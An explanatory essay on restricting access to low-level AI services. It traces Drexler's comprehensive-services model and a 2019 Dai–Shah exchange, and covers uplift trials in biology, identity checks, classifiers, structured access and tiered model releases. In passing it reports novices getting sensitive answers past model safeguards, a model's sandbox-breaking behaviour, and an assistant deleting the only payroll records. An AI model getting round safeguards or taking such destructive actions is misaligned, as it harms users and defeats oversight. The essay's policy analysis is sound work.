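# Restricting access to low-level AI services as a way to reduce risk when many providers offer them

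## What is a low-level AI service, and where does the idea of restricting access to it come from?

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user or for another system. Low-level services are those that developers build many other products on, such as a program that writes code, a program that models proteins, or a general language model that a company sells through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests and receive answers). A high-level service combines several low-level services to do something more complex, such as planning a laboratory's experiments or handling a firm's accounts.

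Governments and AI companies can try to reduce risk by limiting who may use low-level services, because someone who cannot get these services will struggle to assemble a dangerous system from them. This approach is fragile because it depends on the services being scarce. Where many providers offer much the same service, a customer refused by one may just go to another. Two writers on AI safety briefly discussed this difficulty in early 2019, in an exchange about a model of AI development by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology.

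### Drexler's model

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposed looking at what AI developers already produce, which is systems that do particular jobs, and extending the trend. On his account, general capability comes from a growing collection of services that together cover nearly every task, so no single system has to do everything. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Much of the writing on advanced AI at that time assumed instead that an intelligence greater than ours would arrive as a single agent with its own goals and the ability to rewrite itself, an assumption Drexler thought was a poor guide.

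For Drexler, a service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tightened this definition in a summary of Drexler's report, posted to the online forum LessWrong under the same title. Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) says that a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. These bounds don't limit skill. A translation system with a deep knowledge of engineering and history would still count, because its job ends once it has translated the text. "Low-level" therefore describes a service's place beneath other services, and a low-level service may be very powerful.

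A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, one of Drexler's examples, combines several narrower services. When a passenger asks to go to the chemist's, one component turns the sound into words and another works out what they mean. A vision component identifies the road, cyclists and parked vans, while a planning component chooses a route and a path through the traffic. In a tree diagram, the ride is at the top and these narrower services are branches below it. The lower services also belong to other trees. A hospital could use the same speech recognition for dictated notes, and a warehouse robot could use much the same vision component.

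Drexler expects high-level services throughout the economy to use and coordinate lower-level ones. He lists theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy among the likely services, and puts computer hacking next to computer security. Hacking and security services need many of the same components, especially a program that can read code and find its flaws.

The collection is comprehensive because some services build other services. If no existing service can do a client's task, a development service can train a new system for it or combine existing ones. If the task is beyond the development service too, Drexler imagines a further layer of broader and costlier research services that search for suitable designs, training methods and data. In principle the collection can fill any gap in itself, which is why he regards it as a form of general intelligence. Anyone deciding which services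 to restrict therefore has to consider that a customer with access to a capable development service may be able to have it build a restricted one.

The model also has safety advantages. Shah points out that services exchange information through defined channels, so an operator can see which lower-level services a given service is using and notice when something looks wrong. Some services, called protective services, would exist mainly to reduce risk. Drexler mentions specialists in technical security, systems that criticise and attack other systems' proposals, and testing before and after release.

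Neither of the model's early commentators accepted all of it. Shah agreed that collections of services would come first, but he expected a single integrated system to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. His reason was that systems learning a whole task end to end had been overtaking structured designs in vision and language. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), found the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. If Shah is right, the tree of services describes a stage in the development of AI, and restricting low-level services would become less effective once that stage passed.

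### What Drexler says about bad actors

Drexler's section on the risks of his model includes one short paragraph on people who would use AI services to do harm on purpose. He writes that the services are neutral in their possible uses and that people can already turn them to harmful ends. More advanced services could give such people more power, in some ways that are already expected and others that nobody has yet imagined, but they could also help to detect bad actors and defend against them. He concludes that the threats and the possible remedies "call for exploration and study of novel policy options".

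He doesn't mention licences, identity checks or limits on sale in the paragraph, and he doesn't estimate whether the defensive uses would outweigh the harmful ones. Restricting access to basic services is one option he left open.

### The exchange of January 2019

The suggestion came up in the comments beneath Shah's summary. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, complained that Drexler had devoted only three short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages to what Dai calls human safety problems. Dai uses the term for the ways people go wrong when technology changes their situation faster than they can adapt. He also disliked treating the remaining danger as a matter of how humans choose to use their tools, because a developer could read that as permission to build one more service and leave the consequences to somebody else. He wanted to ask how to design systems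 of humans and AI to minimise the total risk.

Shah was more hopeful. He replied that a world of AI services would already need services for testing, monitoring and adversarial checking, and that it seemed fairly easy to add others that assess how disruptive a new technology will be or what blind spots people have. Dai asked how anyone would build those, since there is little data on how novel technologies disrupt societies, and a narrow system trained on the past could easily miss what was new. Dai thought a general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but AI would already have produced many risky technologies by the time one existed.

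Shah conceded that he could not really say how to build such services. Instead, he compared CAIS to iterated amplification, a proposed method of training AI in which a system splits a hard question into easier ones, and keeps splitting those until a basic system can answer each piece. CAIS, as he understood it, is the claim that something similar will happen across machine learning by default and in a decentralised way. At any given moment, the things people can do with AI would look like a shallow tree, one or two levels deep, with a larger task at the top and individual services as the leaves.

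Dai accepted the picture and restated his worry in its terms. The crucial protective services might appear only fairly high in the tree or outside it altogether, which presumably means that no combination of the available services would yield them. If the parts of dangerous services arrive before the protective services do, withholding those parts is an obvious way to gain time, but Dai said that people in such a world would probably struggle to restrict the lower-level services "as a risk-reduction measure". Shah replied that this seemed right, adding, "I don't think anyone is arguing against that claim".

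In this short remark, Dai did not say which service to restrict, who should restrict it, or why doing so would be hard. Shah agreed without giving a reason. Their agreement shows only what two well-informed people found obvious in 2019. Still, the remark states the problem compactly, and it treats restriction as desirable but probably unachievable.

In the same thread, another commenter, Peter McCluskey, discussed restricting access to high-level services. On his reading of Drexler, senior decision-makers would have a strategic planning service powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to services of that kind. The public would have the rest. McCluskey noted that this depends on relatively responsible organisations getting well ahead of everyone else, which he thought plausible but among the weakest parts of the analysis. It also depends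 on the public services being too weak to be dangerous in combination. He imagined combining a robotic car, a translation program, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover and saw no threat, but admitted that failing to find risks in a few minutes was not much of an argument.

Restricting only high-level services is less disruptive because it leaves ordinary users alone. It fails if they can rebuild a restricted service from unrestricted ones. Dai raised this possibility when he asked why someone could not connect a planning service to a service that executes plans, and connect both to the internet. Restricting the lower-level services would close this route, but it would also hinder everyone who uses them for harmless purposes.

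### Access control, misuse and accident

Access control consists of rules about who may use a service and for what, and the means of enforcing them. A full rule specifies the user, the service and the use. For example, a company might allow university laboratories whose identity it has verified to run a protein-design model for vaccine research, but forbid them to run it on toxins. Many real rules specify less. An export ban applies to particular users whatever their purpose, while a clause against writing malicious software applies to every customer. A developer that decides not to release a model removes the service altogether.

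The three parts need different kinds of enforcement. A provider can check a customer's identity once, before supplying anything, but it has to monitor the customer's purposes for as long as the requests continue. This monitoring is practical only while the model stays on machines the provider controls, an arrangement known as structured access. Terms of use that nobody enforces are not access control in this sense, however strict their wording.

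Misuse is harm that a user intends, as when a criminal has a code-writing service produce ransomware. An accident is harm that neither the user nor the developer intended, as when an office manager asks an automated assistant to tidy up some old files and it deletes the only copy of the payroll records. Drexler's paragraph on bad actors concerns misuse, but he also warns that services coupled together could develop risky behaviour that nobody designed, which could cause harm without a malicious user. Some harms don't fit either category well. For example, Drexler worries about addictive services that please the people they hurt, where a supplier may well intend the addiction but not the damage. Dai's phrase about risk reduction covers all of these harms, because his concern was total risk.

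### Three kinds of decentralisation

Shah spoke of services developing in a decentralised way. "Decentralised" can describe development, where many organisations can create capable models; supply, where many organisations run such models and offer them to customers; or control over use, where customers decide what the systems do by choosing the tasks, the inputs and any further training.

These can vary separately. A few developers may publish open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and hundreds of firms may then supply services based on them. Or a few suppliers may serve millions of customers who do mostly as they please. Cloud computing works this way. Amazon owns the servers and could switch any of them off, but it makes its money by renting them out and mostly lets customers run the software they like.

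One can object that while development and supply remain concentrated, customers control use only as long as their suppliers allow it, because whoever holds the models and the machines can cut them off. This is largely right, and access control relies on it, because a supplier can enforce a rule only on customers who need that supplier. But cutting customers off may be hard, since contracts bind the supplier and a company that shuts out too many paying customers damages its own business.

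Limiting access to a basic service is hard when its supply is decentralised. If only two or three companies can offer a good version, they may be able to limit access quite effectively, even if thousands of firms build products on top of it. The plausibility of Dai's remark therefore depends on whether the decentralisation is in the supply of the basic service or in the products built on it, and neither Dai nor Shah said which he had in mind.

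### How well the model fits the market

Drexler finished his report a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, he judged that his abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, although the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Language models were instead a single general technology that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to particular roles through further training and instructions. He also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought and seemed likely to be developed, though he still saw little need for them. He thought the risks he had listed in 2019, including bad actors, had become more concrete and urgent.

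The market in late 2026 still follows that pattern. Companies sell access to general models, and other companies turn those models into products for programmers, lawyers or doctors. Specialised scientific tools, such as those for modelling proteins, still exist alongside them. Agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, use search engines, code interpreters and other models. Together these services form a tree like the one in Shah's diagram, as can be seen when a coding agent splits a job into parts.

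Today the service beneath most of the others is the general model, the broadest of them all, whereas Drexler expected services to become narrower towards the bottom of the tree, as they do in his self-driving car example. The same model may also work at several levels of one job, drawing up the plan at the top and then writing the individual functions at the bottom, so "high-level" and "low-level" describe the work it is doing more than the kind of system it is. A supplier for Drexler's car could withhold the vision component and still sell speech recognition, but a company with one general model has no separate code-writing product to withhold while it goes on selling translation. It has to screen its customers or their requests instead.

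## Why might restricting basic services reduce risk?

The main argument for restricting basic services is that a harm may become possible before the protection against it does. This happens when the harmful task needs only one or two basic services, while the protection needs many layers of services built on top of them. Keeping the basic services away from likely wrongdoers for a while shortens the period when they could do the harm and no one could prevent it.

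Suppose that in 2030 a code-reading service becomes good enough for an ordinary criminal to break into hospital networks with it. A service that protects hospitals has to do more: find the same flaws, write repairs, test them on old scanners and infusion pumps, and install them without shutting down a ward. Developers don't have that service working until 2033, so hospitals go three years without protection. If providers keep criminals from using the code-reading service until 2031, the gap falls to two years.

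The gain depends on who keeps access. If providers withhold the service from everyone until 2031, the people building the protective service also lose a year. Their product arrives in 2034, so the gap is still three years. The argument therefore supports blocking only attackers, and a provider who can't tell them from defenders gains little by restricting access. If the protective service never arrives, even blocking every attacker for a year only delays the attacks by a year.

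### Why protection might take longer

In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler, Dai worried that protective services might appear only high in the tree, and he referred readers to the third idea in his short 2018 post, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*. The idea borrows a concept from theoretical computer science, the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels by the form of the question. The bottom level contains problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast. The next level contains questions about whether a solution exists, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. An example is whether some input of a given length will crash a particular program. The level above that includes questions such as whether the program has a version, below a certain size, that no such input can crash. Most computer scientists believe that every level contains problems harder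 than those below it, though nobody has proved this.

Dai claims that several approaches to AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) will speed up the kinds of intellectual work that resemble problems low in the hierarchy. That would be bad if the work we most need resembles problems high in the hierarchy or lies outside it. He gave philosophical progress as an example of the work we need. When a reader asked him to explain, he imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an AI that is very good at developing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. If more than one nation has access to the AI and it faithfully helps each of them, nuclear weapons arrive sooner relative to everything else, even though everyone would prefer that nobody developed them.

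The two questions about crashing a program suggest why attack might be easier than defence, since the attacker needs only one input that works and the defender has to deal with all of them. But the hierarchy is only an analogy here, and Dai doesn't show that protective work as a whole is higher in it than harmful work. A problem that is hard in general may also be easy in a particular case. For example, a programmer can often repair a flaw in one line once it's found. Many crimes also take several steps. A thief who breaks into a bank's network still has to move the money and launder it without being noticed. Anyone who claims that harmful uses will become possible before protective ones therefore needs to show this for each threat separately.

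### Could the defenders get there first?

Drexler argues that defenders could get well ahead of at least one danger, superintelligent agents that don't share our values. Very capable services can exist before such agents do, he says, and people could use them to prepare. They would first run design contests between teams of simulated attackers and defenders. The attackers would have more capable methods, but the defenders would have far greater resources, which a prepared world could provide. People would then install the successful defences early and generously. They would use surveillance to set an upper limit on what any untrustworthy group could physically do, and keep security measures comfortably ahead of that limit.

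He adds that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security. This is a fair reply to the idea that defenders must always deal with attacks one at a time, because a proof covers every input at once. But a proof covers only what it describes, and most hospital software has no such proof.

Drexler calls his plan an abstract sketch. He also concedes that crude versions might need strong interventions or tight limits on people's physical resources, so the plan may still rely on restriction, but of something other than AI services. It also requires a good deal of surveillance.

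Shah expected people to develop protective services too, on the general grounds that AI has steadily taken on more complex tasks and will probably continue to do so. This is some reason to expect protective services eventually, but it is little evidence about whether they will arrive before the dangerous combinations, and the timing argument depends on that order.

Drexler had argued that powerful services can come before superintelligent agents, allowing a period of "unopposed preparation". Dai couldn't see where this period would come from. He asked why someone wouldn't build an agent out of those services, or use them to design one, as soon as they could. The agents would then arrive at nearly the same time as the services, leaving no time to prepare unopposed. Shah suggested that Drexler might not consider such an agent much more capable than the collection of services around it. Dai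 replied that Drexler then wouldn't have needed a special plan for defending the world against agents, because ordinary policing and military defence would be enough.

Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to need conceptual breakthroughs that services don't. Shah said one reason to believe this was that existing methods produced systems that planned over limited periods, and nobody quite knew how to extend them to very long-term plans. Dai asked why that breakthrough should come later than those needed for a full collection of services. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

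The head start looks even shorter for criminals and terrorists, because someone like a blackmailer doesn't have to wait for a new kind of agent. Shah read this part of the report as an argument about accidents with superintelligent agents, and thought it left open whether people might use the services maliciously. Drexler himself expects the capacity for AI research to spread widely, and warns that without constraints on the system as a whole, people will be able to build AI that is "radically unsafe" or serves "abhorrent purposes".

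If capability spreads in this way, someone has to give defenders a head start, and restricting access is one way to do so. A developer could give a new code-reading service to the maintainers of widely used software some months before offering it to the public. On this view, restricting access would provide the preparation time that Drexler assumed, and Dai's objection becomes a reason to try it, though this leaves open whether it can work.

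### A simple model

How much a restriction achieves depends on how many harmful projects need the service, how well the gate works, and what people do after the gate stops them. A rough formula puts these together:

Risk removed = u × b × (1 − s)

Here u is the share of expected harm that wouldn't happen if nobody could use the service or anything like it. The variable b is the share of malicious applicants whom the gate stops, and s is the chance that a stopped applicant finds a good enough substitute, such as another company's service or a downloadable model.

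Suppose that u is 0.6 and b is 0.9, meaning that the service matters to most of the harm and the gate works well. If one in ten stopped applicants finds a substitute, the restriction removes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%, of the expected harm. If nine in ten find one, the same restriction removes only 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 5%. Improving the gate in the second case, so that b rises from 0.9 to 0.99, increases the reduction only from about 5% to about 6%.

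These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured all three quantities for any AI service. According to the timing argument, s starts low and protection arrives before it rises. Later sections discuss how quickly s rises and how much one unrestricted provider raises it for everyone.

The formula also assumes that a substitute is as good as the original. If it gives only half the help, a fair adjustment is to count each substitution as half of one. With s at 0.9, the restriction then removes about 30% of the harm instead of 5%. A restriction can therefore still reduce harm after a weaker substitute appears.

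A more worrying assumption is that malicious applicants are much alike. Suppose nine in ten are clumsy and account for a fifth of the expected harm, while the rest are skilled and account for the other four-fifths. The gate stops 95% of the clumsy applicants, and one in ten of those finds a substitute. It stops half of the skilled applicants, and nine in ten of those find a substitute. The provider can accurately report that 77% of malicious applicants got neither the service nor a substitute. With u at 0.6, that seems to imply that harm falls by about 46%, but weighting each group by its expected harm gives a fall of about 13%.

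The formula omits people who would have used the service to reduce risk. If the restriction blocks a hospital's security team, the attacks that team would have prevented should be subtracted from the estimated benefit. The formula also assumes that the number of people who want to do harm is fixed, though easy access may tempt some who would otherwise never have tried.

### How much harm depends on AI services?

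Nobody can observe the harm that would have happened without a service, so researchers usually measure uplift, which is how much the service raises a person's chance of completing a task. Uplift can be used to estimate u. If a service makes its users R times as likely to succeed, and they make the same number of attempts, then a share 1 − 1/R of their successes depends on it. Doubling the chance of success gives a share of one half, and the illustrative u of 0.6 requires an R of 2.5. The share of all harm that depends on the service will be lower if some wrongdoers never use it.

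Most of the careful evidence concerns biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

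Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, but the trial was a weak test because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

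Some smaller results favoured the AI group. More of its members succeeded at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed significance), and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a model they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the formula above, the central estimate means that about 30% of successes depended on AI. The top of the range gives 62%, and the bottom means that AI made success less likely. The invented u of 0.6 is therefore just inside the 95% range, but well above the central estimate.

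A real weapons project would be harder than the trial in several respects. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and people may have become better at using them.

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Among the 57 participants, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly nine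 in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which doesn't suggest a high b for that kind of restriction.

The two studies' results differ partly because laboratory work needs skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. This kind of test score turned out to be a poor guide to what a novice could do in the laboratory.

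People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. There are far fewer of these experts than novices, but each starts much closer to being able to do serious damage. A trial of novices can't show how much AI would help these experts.

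Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack proportionally. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity or virology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecast for the trial by Hong and colleagues was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. After learning the result, they gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 if 25% of participants in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their estimate was 0.3% if AI gave no such advantage.

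If AI accounts for the whole difference, it accounts for 57% of the risk in that imagined case. This is close to the illustrative u of 0.6, but it depends on a fivefold uplift, which the trial did not find. The respondents didn't expect one soon either. Their median forecast was that, if the trial were repeated, the success rate with AI would be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had just been badly wrong in the other direction, so there is reason not to rely much on either figure. The outbreaks also include laboratory accidents, which restricting AI services might do little to prevent.

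Computer crime has no laboratory stage, so u may well be higher there, though none of these trials tested it. If a model can carry out an attack by itself, the skill of the person using it matters less.

Well-resourced groups, at the other end of the scale from novices, are the most able to pass an identity check under a false name or pay for a substitute. Even if AI helps them a great deal, b may be low and s high for them, much like the skilled tenth in the example above.

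A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider what is already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, which people could already get. Those with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those with Beam scored 0.4, but the trial was small and one participant was an extreme outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a small comparison between two models can't show that. The comparison was still sensible for a decision about Beam, because if a would-be attacker can already use Kimi K3, withholding Beam removes only whatever extra help Beam would have given.

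## How does a provider restrict access to an AI service?

A provider that runs an AI service on its own machines can check who a customer is, screen and record each request as it arrives, and later cut off the customer's access. AI companies now do all of this for some of their most capable models.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a water company wants to test whether an outsider could break into the software that runs its pumps. She wants to use Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considers its most capable model for cybersecurity and supplies only to customers it has vetted. Her company has to apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is open only to paying customers.

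An administrator applies once for the whole company. He gives its legal name, address and business registration number, shows his own passport or another photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Banks use similar checks, known as know-your-customer checks. He also describes the company's security work and declares that its staff log in with more than a password and replace their API keys (codes that let software use the account) at least every seven days. Anyone who stole a key would have the company's permissions, which is presumably why Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as the date for banning long-lived keys.

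Anthropic then decides what the water company may do. Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for those that run such tests on power grids, flight systems or the networks that carry payments between banks. The water company will probably get Defense Access, since running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify a customer for a higher tier. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

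Once Anthropic approves the company, the administrator gives the engineer access and she sends her request. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, check the request, and her tier makes them more permissive about security work. Fable 5.2, the version of the same model that anyone can buy, has stricter classifiers. They block tasks such as penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system), and the customer gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

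No tier allows extortion, attacks that knock a service offline, or any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last rule catches only people who admit a malicious purpose, so the provider has to rely heavily on monitoring. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt, and it has people review the activity that its automated systems flag. If Anthropic sees a breach of its policies, it can narrow or withdraw the water company's access at any time.

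The identity check confirms that a customer exists but provides little evidence of what the customer intends to do. For Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore asks for evidence that is harder to fake. A testing firm might show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A criminal gang could meet these conditions with enough time, money and qualified people, and a dishonest employee of a genuine firm already meets them. For some of the other safeguards, including background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the applicant's own declaration.

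An approved customer might also pass the service on to someone else. By default, Anthropic lets customers use the programme only on their own code, products and systems. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval. Under the "managed service" option, the clients receive finished work, such as a report or repaired code, and can't give the model instructions. In terms of Shah's tree, the client buys a high-level service without getting access to the low-level one. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

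The company sells its own service on the same principle. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because they can try to steer it. That seems right, but an attacker could also use a list of serious flaws, so the arrangement is safe only if customers scan their own code.

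### Why the model has to stay on the provider's machines

The idea of controlling AI by hosting it is older than these models. In 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues suggested "central access licensing" in their report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Customers would use a service, such as image recognition, through a central provider without seeing its technical details. The provider could limit how fast customers used the service, which would hinder large-scale abuse. It could also forbid malicious use in its terms, giving it grounds for legal action. The report proposed exploring this idea but didn't test it.

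In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) defines structured access as having two parts. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another version of it. A provider needs both because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the model's parameters can train the refusals away.

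Use controls can be part of the model or part of the procedure for using it. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical writing from the training data, or could vet applicants and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. Vetting leaves the model's medical knowledge available to approved users. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, were also procedural. The company treated picking out keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case.

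A provider that hosts its model can enforce such rules because customers receive only the model's output. The provider can watch what customers ask for, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can do none of this once customers have downloaded the model, and they can pass copies to people the provider would have refused.

A developer also can't make a downloaded model safe by leaving something out. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane points out that anyone who found a replacement for the code had full use of the model, while everyone else couldn't use it at all.

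To protect a model that runs on the user's computer, a developer can encrypt the parameters so that the model works well only with a secret key, or make the model so sensitive to changes that further training ruins it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle, since the user controls the computer. Developers sometimes have to run the model there anyway, because a product like the self-driving car in Drexler's example can't depend on always having an internet connection.

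Hosting a model makes it harder to copy, but not impossible. A customer can collect a large number of the model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. To limit this, Shevlane suggests quotas on requests. When Anthropic launched the Fable models in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect distillation, because a competitor could use it to build a model nearly as capable and release it without safeguards. Someone might also steal the parameters from the provider's servers, so structured access also needs good ordinary computer security.

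Shevlane's chapter shows what hosting makes possible, but it doesn't measure whether OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 prevented any misuse or how much harder they made it. He concedes that hosting may cost too much for small developers, including many university laboratories. He suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to what. This could help in a decentralised ecosystem, but it would cover only developers who chose or were required to join.

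### Matching answers to users

A vaccine researcher might ask a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone trying to make a virus that escapes the immune system might ask the same question. A provider that looks only at the question has to answer both or refuse both. Asking the user to explain doesn't help much, because anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher.

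Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes to settle such cases with credentials verified outside the conversation. The model starts to answer, and a classifier decides whether the answer belongs to a risk category such as advanced virology. If it does, the system checks whether the user is verified for that category. A user who isn't gets a refusal that names the missing verification. The provider would publish the requirements so that researchers could get credentials before they needed them.

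Wybitul suggests starting with two categories of request. Users would need no verification for everyday questions and general programming. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, they would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from one of its representatives. In borderline cases the model would finish its answer, and the provider would keep fuller records and review them later. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

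Wybitul also proposes building the classifier into the model, using a method called gradient routing. Providers usually make a separate classifier less capable than the model it monitors so that it runs fast, but it may then fail to recognise some of what the model produces. With gradient routing, only examples from virology would adjust a small module within the model during training, and a gate would learn to open whenever the model needed that module. In use, opening the gate would trigger the credential check. The method depends on the specialist knowledge ending up only in the module, because otherwise the model could answer with the gate shut.

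Despite its title, the paper is a proposal. Wybitul leaves the choice of verification methods and risk categories to later work, and says that nobody has yet shown that his version of gradient routing works in large language models. He didn't test whether people could gain access with false credentials. A user's affiliation is also only a rough guide to their purpose. Checking it would stop an impostor with no institution, but not a virologist who meant to misuse her own laboratory's access.

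*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives access restrictions a more modest role. It proposes limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses, alongside training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, and security against theft. The paper is a research plan and does not measure how often vetting would admit malicious users. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had agreed with Dai in 2019 that people would struggle to restrict low-level services. The two positions are compatible because a company can restrict its own model even if someone else supplies an equivalent.

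### When malicious applicants are rare

A check can be accurate and still reject far more honest people than criminals. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for a service and 10 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 1% of the others:

Malicious applicants stopped = 10 × 0.90 = 9

Legitimate applicants rejected = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 1,100 of the rejected applicants is malicious. A rejection is therefore very weak evidence that somebody is dangerous, and a provider that reported every rejected applicant to the police would accuse thousands of innocent people. The check has still done what it was meant to do, because b in the formula from the previous section is 0.9 and doesn't depend on the 10,000 innocent applicants who were rejected.

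The provider could review the rejected applications again. If the second review has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first review's, it will readmit all but about 100 of the legitimate applicants. It will also readmit, on average, about one of the nine malicious ones, so b falls to 0.81. Reading 10,000 files at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours.

It may be better for the provider to let everyone use the ordinary service and check only those who want its advanced security features. If 10,000 people apply for these features, including the same 10 malicious ones, the check still stops nine but rejects only about 100 legitimate applicants. About one rejected applicant in 12 is then malicious. This is a good argument for dividing access into tiers, as long as the malicious applicants can't do what they want with the ordinary service.

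Malicious applicants can also apply more than once. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If a malicious applicant had a 10% chance of approval each time and the decisions were independent, seven attempts over six weeks would give a 52% chance of getting in. A reviewer who can see the earlier applications should be able to lower that chance, but it would be closer to 52% for someone who can produce a convincing new identity for each attempt.

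False alarms matter less when each one does the user little harm. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it set up Fable to pass blocked requests to an older model, since a weaker answer is usually better than a refusal. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests. If malicious sessions are as rare as malicious applicants in the example, nearly all the affected sessions were harmless.

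### The tiered releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, in April 2026 and did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's explanation that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety. It restricted access to give defenders a head start, as the timing argument recommends.

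By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months. It was still withholding its own from the public because a public release would require "highly robust safeguards", which it said neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

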